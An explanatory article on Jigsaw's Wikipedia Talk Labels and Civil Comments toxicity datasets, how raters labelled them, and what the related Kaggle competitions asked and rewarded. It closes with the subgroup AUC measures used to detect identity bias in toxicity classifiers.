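# Jigsaw's Toxicity Datasets and Kaggle Competitions: Wikipedia Talk Labels and Civil Comments

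## How were the Wikipedia comments collected and labelled?

Jigsaw's toxicity datasets are large public collections of online comments. Several paid online workers (crowd raters) judged each comment for rudeness or abuse. The earliest dataset, Wikipedia Talk Labels, came out in 2017 and covers discussions among editors of English Wikipedia. A later, much larger dataset covers comments from Civil Comments, a platform that hosted comments for news sites until it closed in 2017. Jigsaw also used the data for competitions on Kaggle, a Google-owned website where a host posts data and a task, and entrants compete to build the best-scoring model. The first competition, on the Wikipedia comments, opened in December 2017.

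Jigsaw is a unit of Google that now describes itself as an incubator. Reisinger (2016), in *Google’s Plan To Fight ‘Violent Extremism’*, reported that Google Ideas became Jigsaw in February 2016, with a brief that included violent extremism, online censorship and digital attacks. In 2017 Jigsaw launched Perspective API, a free service that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw plans to close it on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective API grew out of the same collaboration with the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, that produced the Wikipedia labels.

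In Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw describes a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that would probably cause a participant to quit the conversation. Read strictly, this definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. However, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone. The toxicity labels therefore cover more comments than the published definition does.

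### Recovering the comments

The method for labelling the Wikipedia comments comes from *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2017), a study of personal attacks, which are a narrower category than toxicity. Wulczyn worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, and Thain and Dixon at Jigsaw. They wanted to know how common personal attacks are on Wikipedia, who makes them and what happens afterwards. Wikipedia forbids personal attacks, but nobody can read tens of millions of comments to see how often people break the rule. So they paid people to label a small sample, trained a classifier on those labels, and ran it over the remaining comments.

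Every Wikipedia article and every user has a talk page, where editors discuss changes and sometimes comment on other editors. A talk page is an ordinary wiki page, so anyone can delete what is on it. Editors usually remove personal attacks quickly, and many users clear their own talk pages after reading the messages. A snapshot of the pages from a single day would therefore miss much of the material the study was about.

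Wulczyn and colleagues collected the comments from Wikipedia's revision history, which contains every saved version of each page. Using a public copy from January 2016, they compared each version with the one before it and treated the text that an edit had added as a comment. This gave 95.1 million comments. Removing messages from bot accounts left 75.7 million, and then removing administrative templates left 63.4 million, dating from 2004 to 2015.

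The reconstruction has some errors. An edit that reworks an old comment can enter the corpus as a separate comment. Cécillon, Labatut and colleagues (2020), in *WAC*, also found that when a user adds posts to several conversations in one edit, the posts appear as a single comment. Some attacks, quite possibly the worst, are missing from the corpus because Wikipedia allows revisions containing personal attacks to be removed from the public record.

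### The question and the raters

Raters on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower saw a comment and the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" They could tick that it attacked the recipient, attacked a third party, reported or quoted an attack, contained another kind of attack, or contained no attack. Wulczyn and colleagues had tested several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement among raters. For the study itself, they used only the presence or absence of an attack.

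Each rater first had to pass a test of ten questions with known answers, a mix of attacks and harmless comments. A score below 70% disqualified a rater, which removed about the worst 2%. After that, one question in ten was a hidden test. Robert Munro (2017) of CrowdFlower explained that raters could continue only while they kept answering these correctly, and that the minimum of ten judgements per comment was high for the platform, where three to five was more common.

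Even so, the raters disagreed a good deal. The study measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which sets the disagreement observed against the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raters reached 0.45. If raters ticked "attack" in 12% of all judgements, two judgements picked at random from the whole dataset would differ about 21% of the time (2 × 0.12 × 0.88). With an alpha of 0.45, two judgements of the same comment would differ about 12% of the time. A pair of raters would therefore agree on about 88 comments in 100, largely because most comments are plainly harmless, and agreement of that kind does little to raise alpha.

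An agreement score of 0.45 is low by the usual standards of content analysis, where researchers commonly ask for 0.8 and discard data below 0.667. However, Munro called it good agreement for a task like this, and Wulczyn and colleagues noted that other crowdsourced studies of toxic behaviour had reported similar scores. The score suggests that a single rater's label is not very reliable, but a later test in the same study shows that combining the labels of ten raters helps considerably.

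### Where the attacks in the sample come from

A random sample alone would have contained too few attacks to be of much use for training. A majority of raters saw an attack in only 0.9% of 37,611 randomly chosen comments, or fewer than 350. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom administrators had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around each block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks, which brought the share in the combined set of 115,737 comments to 11.7%.

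This mixture makes attacks about 13 times as common in the data as on Wikipedia's talk pages, so neither the share of attacks nor the share of false alarms measured on the data carries over to live discussion. On these figures, roughly 97% of the attacks come from the blocked users' comments, so a model trained on the data learns mostly from the sort of abuse that administrators notice and punish. It has little chance to learn to recognize the kinds of attack that rarely get anyone blocked, because the data contains few of them.

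### Fractional labels against majority labels

The usual way to train a model on ten judgements per comment is to take the majority's answer, so a comment that seven of the ten raters call an attack is simply labelled an attack. The alternative is to keep the fraction, 0.7. Wulczyn and colleagues suspected that a comment everyone calls an attack differs in kind from one that only six raters in ten do, yet majority voting gives both the same label.

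They tested both with two fairly simple types of classifier, logistic regression and a small neural network (a multi-layer perceptron). The models' inputs were counts of short pieces of text, either words and word pairs or runs of one to five characters, and did not include who wrote a comment or what came before it. They used three fifths of the comments for training, one fifth for tuning and comparing the models, and one fifth for the final test.

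The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For this measure, a comment counted as an attack if most of its raters called it one. The second measure, Spearman's rank correlation, compares the ranking of comments by the model's scores with their ranking by the fraction of raters who called them attacks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

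| Classifier | Text pieces | AUC, majority labels | AUC, fractional labels | Rank correlation, majority labels | Rank correlation, fractional labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Words | 0.9462 | 0.9555 | 0.532 | 0.652 |
| Logistic regression | Characters | 0.9618 | 0.9624 | 0.592 | 0.667 |
| Neural network | Words | 0.9525 | 0.9615 | 0.561 | 0.663 |
| Neural network | Characters | 0.9590 | 0.9659 | 0.588 | 0.682 |

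Models trained on fractional labels did better in every comparison. Their gain in rank correlation is large but unsurprising, since majority labels contain no information about fractions. The gain in AUC is more interesting because it shows that training on the fraction of raters who objected also improved predictions of the majority label. The AUC gains are small, though, and close to zero for logistic regression on characters. Models using character sequences also did better than those using words throughout, probably because the misspellings and disguised swear words common in abusive comments still share character sequences with the usual spellings.

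Later studies of other tasks support part of this. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that the spread of votes is the correct target for any model that outputs probabilities. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which studies arguments that leave a step unstated, recall for the most disputed class rose from 0.608 to 0.706 with fractional labels, although the two models also differed in their training objective. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), yes-or-no labels did better when the model had to commit to an answer, while fractional labels better matched the raters' uncertainty. A "yes" there needed only one rater, so the comparison is not quite the same. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found that, for sexism in Arabic posts, fractional labels changed where a model matched its raters more than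 how closely it matched them overall. Fractional labels look clearly worthwhile for predicting how divided people will be, but they may or may not help predict the majority's verdict.

### How many raters is the model worth?

To put the model's AUC of 0.96 in context, Wulczyn and colleagues compared the model with people. They took 8,000 comments, half from the random sample and half from the blocked users, and had 20 raters label each. For each comment, they split the raters at random, treated the labels of ten as the right answer, and used the labels of between one and ten of the others to predict it. They repeated this 25 times and averaged the results.

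A single rater predicted the majority label of the other ten with an AUC of 0.885. Three raters reached 0.955, five reached 0.971 and ten reached 0.985. The model, a logistic regression, scored 0.972, about the same as five raters. Its rank correlation was 0.660, between that of three raters (0.648) and five (0.683). The paper's claim that the model is as good as three raters is therefore somewhat modest. However, the comparison only measures agreement with more raters from the same pool, so the model and the raters would share any blind spot that the pool has.

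### A threshold at work

To count attacks, Wulczyn and colleagues set the classifier's score threshold at 0.425, the point at which false alarms and missed attacks were equal in number on random comments. At that threshold, recall (the share of attacks that the classifier catches) and precision (the share of flagged comments that are attacks) were both 0.63. The false-positive rate (the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags) was 0.0034.

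In a random sample of 100,000 comments, about 900 would be attacks. The classifier would flag 567 of these and miss 333. It would also flag 337 (0.34%) of the 99,100 harmless comments. That makes 904 flagged comments, more than a third of them harmless. The threshold was chosen to bring this total close to the true number of attacks.

These results are compatible with an AUC above 0.96 because AUC compares one attack with one harmless comment at a time. A real talk page has about 110 harmless comments for every attack, so even a tiny error rate on harmless comments produces many false positives relative to the number of attacks. This problem is hard to see in the training mixture, because at the same error rates, precision would be about 0.96 in a set where 11.7% of comments are attacks. Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective API, advised against using its early models for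 automated moderation because they "make too many errors", and suggested using them to help human moderators choose what to review.

### Attacks on Wikipedia in 2015

The study's analysis of Wikipedia itself used the 2.2 million comments from 2015. Attacks made up 3.1% of comments by anonymous users, whom Wikipedia identifies only by IP address, and 0.5% of comments by registered users. But anonymous users wrote less than a tenth of all comments, so registered users wrote well over half of the attacks.

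Attacks came from both frequent and occasional commenters. Users who made more than 100 comments in the year wrote over 60% of all comments and 30% of the attacks, while people who had made fewer than five comments wrote almost half of the attacks. Nearly 80% of attacks came from about 9,000 users with fewer than five attacks each, but 34 users with more than 20 attacks each accounted for almost 9%.

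The figure for frequent contributors deserves some caution. They wrote about 1.3 million comments, so a false-positive rate of 0.0034 would produce about 4,500 false alarms, while the classifier flagged only about 5,300 of their comments in total. False alarms and missed attacks cancel out when attacks occur at the average rate, but may not in a group that attacks less often. Wulczyn and colleagues checked the classifier's estimates against human labels for several subgroups, including users with more and fewer days of editing, and found them in line. This suggests that the real error rate for frequent contributors is lower than average, though it is hard to tell by how much.

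Most attacks went unpunished. A warning or block followed 11.3% of the flagged comments within seven days. Some flagged comments were not attacks, and correcting for these raises the share to 17.9% of real attacks, assuming that every warning or block was a response to a real attack. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the corpus lacks attacks that administrators removed from the record. Repeat offenders were more likely to be blocked.

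Attacks also came in clusters. Of the comments immediately before and after an attack, 15.6% were also attacks, 22 times the rate next to a harmless comment (0.7%). Wulczyn and colleagues thought one attack might provoke the next, in which case a moderator who steps in early could prevent several. The figures are consistent with this explanation, but they would be much the same if some topics simply make people angry.

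### What went public

The release began with labels for personal attacks and later added two more sets, for aggression and toxicity. The release pages for *Wikipedia Talk Labels: Personal Attacks* and *Wikipedia Talk Labels: Toxicity* each give the size only as "over 100k" comments. Cécillon and colleagues counted 115,864 comments in the attack set, 127 more than in the 2017 paper, and found the same comments in the aggression set. The toxicity set has 159,686 comments, and about 77,000 comments appear in all three sets. The attack labels are yes-or-no judgements, while the other two sets also have numerical ratings.

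The machine-generated scores were also released. The paper describes 63 million of them, but Jigsaw's list of datasets gives the number as about 95 million, which matches the corpus before bots and templates were removed. The Wikipedia Detox project, which included the study, published code for training the attack and aggression models.

Wulczyn and colleagues' main doubt was about their 4,053 raters, "whom we know little about" and whose idea of a personal attack might differ from that of Wikipedia's own editors. The release does include some demographic details. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists gender, age, education and language for the raters of all three sets, which is enough to test whether different groups label differently. Munro proposed that test, relaying a critic's observation that 65% of the raters were men and that the pool leaned towards non-native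 speakers of English. The toxicity raters were similar. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) counts 2,893 of them, of whom 1,913 were men and 1,980 had a college education. Jigsaw's own figure is 5,000 raters, and the other 2,000 or so probably gave no details about themselves.

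## What did the competitions on Wikipedia comments ask, and what won them?

Jigsaw held three Kaggle competitions on comments from Wikipedia talk pages. The first, the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, drew over 4,500 teams between December 2017 and March 2018. Entrants had to predict which of six labels applied to a comment. In 2020 Jigsaw asked for toxicity scores in six languages other than English, and in 2021–22 it asked which of two comments was worse.

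### Six labels that can overlap

At the time of the 2018 challenge, sites using Perspective API could not choose which kinds of toxicity to look for, even though some sites tolerate swearing but not threats. Entrants therefore had to predict six probabilities for each comment, one for each of the labels toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. A comment can have several of these labels or none.

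Each label was a yes or no that recorded what the majority of raters thought, according to the data's entry in the catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Entrants therefore did not have the fractional labels that had given Wulczyn and colleagues better models.

Van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*, counted 223,549 labelled comments:

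| Label | Comments | Share of all comments |
|---|---|---|
| None of the six | 201,081 | 89.9% |
| Toxic | 21,384 | 9.6% |
| Obscene | 12,140 | 5.4% |
| Insult | 11,304 | 5.1% |
| Identity hate | 2,117 | 0.9% |
| Severe toxic | 1,962 | 0.9% |
| Threat | 689 | 0.3% |

The 22,468 comments with at least one label average 2.2 labels each. About 1,100 of them have one of the narrower labels but not "toxic", so the narrower labels are not strictly subtypes of toxicity. Van Aken and colleagues noted that Jigsaw had published no official definitions of the six classes, only its general definition of a toxic comment.

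### The leak and the new scoring rule

Some of the competition's data, including the labels, turned out to be public already. One entrant wrote in *Kaggle: Learning and Reflection from the Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification Challenge* that Jigsaw then collected and labelled more comments for a new test set and extended the competition by a month. CLIST, a site that tracks programming contests, lists the closing date as 21 March 2018. The final training file has 159,571 comments, almost the same number as the toxicity set in Wikipedia Talk Labels (159,686), so it probably consists largely of comments whose labels were already public.

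On 30 January 2018 Jigsaw also changed the scoring. Until then it had used log loss, which for one label on one comment is

log loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the label applies and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Log loss rewards probabilities of the right size as well as a good ranking, which causes trouble when the test set differs from the training set. Suppose 10% of training comments are toxic but only 5% of test comments are. A model that ignores the text and predicts 0.10 every time has an average log loss of 0.215. Changing every prediction to 0.05 lowers this to 0.199, although the model still cannot tell one comment from another.

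Jigsaw said in its notice that it changed the metric because the dataset had changed. The entrant adds that teams had been working on adjustments of this kind. The new metric was the mean of six AUCs, one per label. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them all does not improve it. The mean also gives each label the same weight, however rare it is. If threats were as common in the new test set as in the data overall, a sixth of the score depended on about 200 threatening comments.

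The new test comments differed somewhat from the training comments, which made it hard for entrants to judge their own models. In *Kaggle NLP Competition*, a forum thread for entrants, one reported a network that scored 0.9876 on held-out training data but 0.9842 on the public leaderboard. Kaggle computes the public leaderboard from part of the test set during a competition, and bases the final ranking on the private leaderboard, which it computes from the rest.

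### How the winners reached 0.9885

The winning team scored 0.9885 on the private leaderboard. Like most of the top teams, it used recurrent neural networks, which process a comment word by word and carry information forward from earlier words. *Learning and Reflection* summarizes the winners' method in three parts.

The first reason the winners did well was that they trained networks with different embeddings and combined their predictions. An embedding is the list of numbers a network receives for each word, usually computed in advance from a large body of text. Networks trained with different embeddings make somewhat different mistakes, and averaging their predictions cancels out some of those mistakes.

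The second part was translation. The team had each comment translated into French, German and Spanish and then back into English, which produced three rough paraphrases. They used the paraphrases as extra training data, and at test time they averaged the predictions for the different versions of a comment. When checking their models, they kept all versions of a comment in the same portion of the data, so that no validation set contained paraphrases of training comments. The scores for one type of recurrent network were:

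| Use of translated copies | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9862 |
| In training only | 0.9867 |
| At test time only | 0.9865 |
| Both | 0.9874 |

Using the copies at both stages raised the score by 0.0012, more than the sum of the gains from using them at each stage alone. This may be because a network works better on the odd English of round-trip translations when its training data included such text.

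The third part was pseudo-labelling, in which a team trains a model, uses it to predict labels for the unlabelled test comments, and then trains again, treating those predictions as real labels. The method adds no human judgements, but it lets the model learn from the vocabulary and style of the test comments. This was valuable in 2018 because the test set had changed. Pseudo-labelling raised the winners' score from 0.9880 to 0.9885. *Toxic Comment Classification Challenge*, by Mulyukov, Sheng and colleagues, also reports this gain. It puts the gain from translation at test time at only 0.0003 (from 0.9877 to 0.9880), perhaps because it describes a blend of models that was already strong.

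Much simpler methods scored almost as well. *Learning and Reflection* reports a score of 0.9821 for a linear model based on word counts, 0.9857 for the team's best single network, and 0.9872 for the team's blend of about 35 models. The blend put the team in the top 1%. A cleaning script of more than 400 lines, written to undo misspellings and disguised swear words, made no noticeable difference.

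These small gaps in AUC represent larger relative differences in error. An AUC of 0.9821 means that the model puts 1.79% of pairs in the wrong order, and the winners cut this to 1.15%, a reduction of more than a third. The leaderboard was so crowded that Mulyukov and colleagues finished 1,074th with a score of 0.9858, only 0.0027 below the winners.

### Why AUC looks nearly perfect and F1 does not

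Van Aken and colleagues trained a range of models on the same comments and reported F1 as well as AUC. F1 combines precision and recall, the two measures that Wulczyn and colleagues reported for their attack classifier:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It is high only if both are high. Van Aken and colleagues chose a score threshold for each label and averaged the results over the six labels.

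| Model | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on words | 0.747 | 0.962 |
| Logistic regression on character sequences | 0.776 | 0.975 |
| Convolutional network (detects short word patterns) | 0.776 | 0.981 |
| Best recurrent network | 0.783 | 0.983 |
| Ensemble of all the models | 0.791 | 0.983 |

No model reached an F1 of 0.80. The logistic regression on character sequences matched the convolutional network in F1, and the ensemble, though far more complex, scored only 0.015 higher.

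Threats, like personal attacks on talk pages, are so rare that a model can have an excellent AUC and a poor F1. For example, a model that caught 80% of the 689 threats and wrongly flagged 1% of the other 222,860 comments would find 551 threats and raise about 2,229 false alarms, giving it a precision of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.32. The same model would have an AUC of almost 0.99 if the scores of threats and non-threats followed bell curves of equal width. F1 therefore better reflects what a moderator would see, although it also depends on the threshold and on how common the label is.

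### Were the models wrong, or the labels?

Part of the shortfall in F1 comes from the labels. For the label "toxic", the ensemble missed 1,794 comments that raters had called toxic (false negatives) and flagged 1,581 that raters had not (false positives). Van Aken and colleagues read 200 of each. They disagreed with the label on 23% of the false negatives, often because the writer was quoting an insult or telling someone else not to use it. They thought 53% of the false positives were actually toxic.

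If these samples are representative, the researchers would have agreed with the model rather than the label in about 1,250 of the ensemble's 3,375 errors, or 37%. That rate doesn't apply to the whole dataset, because the researchers checked only the model's errors, and a good model's errors contain a disproportionate share of the wrong labels. Knowing the model's predictions may also have influenced them in close cases. Still, a model that scored much higher on these labels would have to reproduce many judgements that careful readers reject.

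Half of the toxic comments that the models still missed, such as "she looks like a horse", contained no common swear word or slur. About 30% contained rare or misspelled words, 21% a rhetorical question and 11% sarcasm. Of the comments wrongly flagged as toxic, 60% contained swear words, including some in which people swore at themselves, and 17% quoted or referred to someone else's abuse. The models had learned that swear words are a strong sign of toxicity, which is true on average but led them to miss toxic comments without swear words and flag non-toxic comments with them.

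### Which comments count towards a score

Jigsaw released the test labels after the competition, so anyone can test a model on the same comments. The original test file also contains comments that never counted towards the score. TensorFlow's copy omits these, leaving 63,978 test comments. Adding the 159,571 training comments gives 223,549, the total that van Aken and colleagues counted.

Many researchers split the data their own way instead, so their results cannot be compared with the leaderboard. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (Kumar, 2026) used about 128,000 comments for training and 1,500 for testing. The 128,000 are about four fifths of the original training file, so the test comments may well come from that file too. If so, the evaluation did not include the shift between training and test data that made the 2018 competition difficult.

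Kumar also reports F1 rather than AUC. Kumar mainly studies language models that fill in masked words, asking them a yes-or-no question about each label without training them on the task. The best of these reached a micro-F1 of 0.451. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all six labels, so it mostly reflects the common ones. BERT, an older language model that Kumar trained on the comments, reached 0.736, but its macro-F1, the plain average of the six labels' F1 scores, was only 0.404.

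That is far below the 0.747 that van Aken and colleagues obtained with logistic regression on words, but the difference probably has more to do with the small test set and the way Kumar set the thresholds than with any advantage of counting words over BERT. A test set of 1,500 comments contains about five threats, so one or two mistakes can change the F1 for threats a great deal. Kumar set the thresholds using 200 comments, which would on average include fewer than one threat.

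### The 2020 competition: English lessons, foreign tests

The Jigsaw Multilingual Toxic Comment Classification competition tested how well models could detect toxicity in languages with few or no labelled examples. Over 1,500 teams took part, according to ITMO University, whose team came 73rd. The training data were about two million English comments from the two earlier competitions, including Civil Comments. Competitors also got 8,000 validation comments in Turkish, Italian and Spanish. The test set had 63,812 comments in those three languages and in Portuguese, Russian and French, which did not appear in the training or validation data. The score was again AUC, this time for toxicity alone.

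The validation comments came with labels, according to ITMO's account, and Saifee explains in *Kaggle 3rd Place Solution* that the third-placed team trained on them. *Jigsaw Toxic Comment Kaggle*, a set of notes on the solution by a team called Lingua Franca, mistakenly describes the comments as unlabelled.

Most teams relied on XLM-R, a language model trained on text in about 100 languages. After further training on English toxic comments alone, it could recognize toxic comments in other languages reasonably well. Saifee's team added existing single-language BERT models, which did better in their own languages than XLM-R. The team's final entry blended about 30 models and scored 0.9523.

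Competitors could get training data in the six languages by translating the English comments, but this had limited benefit. The ITMO team found that toxic English comments often became much milder in Russian, so a translation could still be labeled "toxic" when it no longer was. Only one of their models benefited from translated data. Saifee considered translations useful but inferior to comments originally written in the language.

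Lingua Franca's method dealt with this in part by replacing the original labels as well. The team trained XLM-R on the English comments and used it to score about 159,000 of them. They attached each score, a number between 0 and 1, to translations of the comment into all six languages. They also had XLM-R score the test comments, and then trained further models on the translations and the test comments together. After each round, they updated the pseudo-label of each test comment:

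new pseudo-label = 0.5 × old pseudo-label + 0.5 × average prediction in this round

A round with a model for one language, such as French or Turkish, updated the pseudo-labels only for comments in that language. Each round gave the next model better labels to learn from, and the team submitted the pseudo-labels as its entry.

A high score obtained with pseudo-labelling is good evidence that the team labelled the 63,812 test comments well, but weaker evidence that its models would label new comments well. Pseudo-labelling is not cheating, because it uses the text of the test comments but not their true labels. A website could do the same with its own recent comments, but it would then need to test the models on later ones. The competition had no set of later comments for this.

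Feedback from the leaderboard is a more serious problem because it reveals something about the true labels. Kaggle showed entrants their score on 30% of the test set after each submission. Lingua Franca ordered its earlier submissions by score. If the prediction for a comment tended to rise with the score, the team raised it further, and if it tended to fall, the team lowered it. Saifee's team used leaderboard feedback to help decide how much weight to give each group of models. A member of the ITMO team said that teams in the top ten had each submitted 300 to 400 times, which gave them many chances to fit their entries to the visible part of the test set. Small differences near the top of the table are therefore weak evidence of which method would work best elsewhere.

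### The 2021–22 competition: which comment is worse?

Jigsaw's fourth Kaggle competition, *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, returned to English Wikipedia comments. In its introduction to the competition, Jigsaw acknowledged the criticism that majority votes discard "meaningful information", so it instead showed raters two comments and asked which was more toxic. A strict rater and a lenient one may disagree about whether either comment is toxic but agree about which is worse.

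Entrants had to score about 14,000 comments. Jigsaw compared the order of these scores with several hundred thousand judgements by raters about which of two comments was worse, and an entry's result was its average agreement with those judgements. Guessing would give about 50%. A perfect result was impossible because raters sometimes ordered the same pair differently. If two out of three raters think comment A is worse, no model can agree with more than two thirds of the judgements on that pair. Jigsaw also recognized that people often choose at random when neither comment is toxic.

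*Which one is more toxic?* (Das, Saha and Das, 2022) reports that the winner among 2,301 teams scored 81.39%, while the paper's own entry came 145th with 79.84%. Jigsaw supplied no training set, so Das, Saha and Das turned the six labels from 2018 into a severity score by adding 12 points for severe toxic, 9 for identity hate, 8 for threat, 6 for insult, 5 for obscene and 4 for toxic. A comment that is toxic, obscene and insulting therefore gets 15 points, while a toxic threat without swearing gets 12, although many people would rank the threat as more severe. Even so, a simple character-sequence model trained on these scores reached 78.57%, less than three percentage points below the winner.

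Das and colleagues also examined the 100 pairs of validation comments on which their best model disagreed most strongly with the raters. They judged that the rater was wrong in 68 cases and the model in 3, and that the comments were equally toxic in the other 29. As in van Aken's study, bad labels are most likely in these cases, so the proportions don't apply to the whole dataset. "Wrong" is also hard to define here, because Jigsaw had asked raters to follow their own notion of toxicity. Comparing pairs removes the problem of raters having different thresholds, but people can still disagree about whether a threat is worse than a slur. Averaging over raters hides that disagreement, much as a majority vote does.

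In 2025 Jigsaw moved away from a single notion of toxicity. Entrants in its Agile Community Rules competition were given a Reddit comment and a rule, such as a ban on advertising or legal advice, and had to estimate the probability that the comment broke the rule (Patil, 2025, *Classifying Community Rule Violations with Transformers*). CLIST lists the competition as closing on 24 October. Many of the leading teams used Qwen, a family of large language models from the Chinese company Alibaba (hasibirok0, Kinosuke and kfsky, 2025, *Jigsaw Agile Community Rules 15th Solution + α*).

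## How did the Civil Comments competition measure bias against identity groups?

Jigsaw held its second Kaggle competition, Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification, in 2019. Three quarters of an entry's score depended on how well the model handled comments that mention particular groups of people, such as Muslims or women. Jigsaw chose this scoring because its own early models had a fault that an ordinary AUC did not reveal.

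### The fault in the early models

Models trained on the Wikipedia comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences about certain groups. In examples from Conversation AI, "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, and a sentence explaining that Muslims follow Islam scored 0.46. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw had audited the raters' labels in advance, but users found the problem. When Fortune (2017) reported on it that September, Jigsaw replied that Perspective API was an early-stage technology and would improve.

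In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the fault to the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since about 9.6% of comments were toxic, roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" must have been toxic, and the model learned to treat the word as a sign of abuse. The same calculation gives about 38% for "homosexual", 19% for "muslim" and 11% for "black". Of the 13 terms for which the paper gives figures, only "gay" was above 50%, so Google's claim that most comments containing terms for race, religion and gender were toxic looks too broad.

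The researchers added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the 127,820 training comments, so that the toxic share of comments containing each affected word fell to the average. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because short comments are more often toxic. They checked 1,000 passages and found that 99.5% were harmless. To test whether any improvement came simply from having more data, they also trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages.

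They tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting about 50 identity terms into templates such as "I am a <IDENTITY> person, ask me anything" and "I hate all <IDENTITY>". The remedy reduced the differences in false-positive rate between terms by 29%, while the control model's differences grew by 5%. AUC on ordinary Wikipedia comments fell only from 0.960 to 0.959.

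Dixon and colleagues distinguished bias in a model from unfairness in its use. Suppose a model gives comments containing the word "gay" toxicity scores that are too high. If a website deletes every comment above some score, the model makes it harder to discuss gay people there. If moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first and publish the harmless ones, harmless comments about gay people are published sooner than other harmless comments.

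### The Civil Comments data

Template sentences are much simpler than real discussion, so Jigsaw also needed real comments with labels for the groups they mention. These came from Civil Comments, a plugin that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. Its users judged the civility of one another's comments before a moderator saw them, according to Coral's *Civil Comments*. When the platform closed in December 2017, it left about two million public comments in an open archive, and Jigsaw had them labelled. The comments and labels are in the public domain under a CC0 licence.

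The training set has 1,804,874 comments, and the public and private leaderboards each have a test set of 97,320. According to *Conversations Toxicity Detection*, a copy of Kaggle's description of the data, up to ten raters saw most comments and chose "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". The label is the fraction who chose "Toxic" or "Very Toxic", so "Hard to Say" counts the same as "Not Toxic". Entrants could train on these fractional labels, unlike in the 2018 competition. For scoring, a comment counted as toxic if its label was at least 0.5, so an even split counted as toxic. According to TensorFlow, raters judging a reply did not see the comment it answered.

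For some of the comments, raters also marked which identities the text mentioned, choosing from 24 options:

| Category | Options |
|---|---|
| Gender | Male, female, transgender, other |
| Sexual orientation | Heterosexual, homosexual (gay or lesbian), bisexual, other |
| Religion | Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist, other |
| Race or ethnicity | Black, white, Asian, Latino, other |
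| Disability | Physical, intellectual or learning, psychiatric or mental illness, other |

Human raters can recognize a mention of an identity group that a list of words would miss. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "people who do not believe in any god".

Sources disagree about how many comments have identity labels. Borkan and colleagues report 450,000, close to the 448,000 in TensorFlow's copy (405,130 in the training set and 42,870 in the two test sets). Conversation AI's slides give about 360,000 without explanation. Jigsaw released the labels in stages, and VentureBeat put the first release at roughly 250,000, so 360,000 may be an intermediate count. These figures all count comments that raters checked for identities, many of which mention none. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task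 Learning for Reducing Identity Bias* (Vaidya, Mai and Ning, 2019) reports 191,671 training comments that mention at least one of the nine identities used in the competition's scoring.

Comments that mention these groups are toxic more often than average, as Borkan and colleagues' figures show:

| Comments mentioning | Number | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Any subject (all comments) | 1,804,875 | 8.0% |
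| Women | 53,429 | 13.7% |
| Men | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| Transgender people | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| Heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.8% |
| Homosexual people | 10,997 | 28.4% |

These shares may not hold for all comments on the platform, because Jigsaw used models to pick some of the comments for identity labelling. They also depend on how comments are counted. Vaidya and colleagues found almost the same number of comments mentioning homosexual people (11,060) but a toxic share of only 19.0%, possibly because they handled evenly split ratings differently.

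### Three comparisons for each group

Borkan and colleagues adapted AUC to measure bias by controlling which toxic and harmless comments the model has to compare. For a given group, they divided the test comments into four sets:

- D⁺ and D⁻ are the toxic and non-toxic comments in the background, which do not mention the group.
- D⁺_g and D⁻_g are the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention the group.

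They then defined three measures:

Subgroup AUC = AUC(D⁻_g + D⁺_g)

BPSN AUC = AUC(D⁺ + D⁻_g)

BNSP AUC = AUC(D⁻ + D⁺_g)

Subgroup AUC is low if the model cannot separate toxic from harmless comments about the group. BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means toxic. It is low if harmless comments about the group score higher than toxic comments about other things, which was the fault in the early models. BNSP ("background negative, subgroup positive") is low if toxic comments about the group score lower than harmless comments about other things, so the model is likely to miss attacks on the group.

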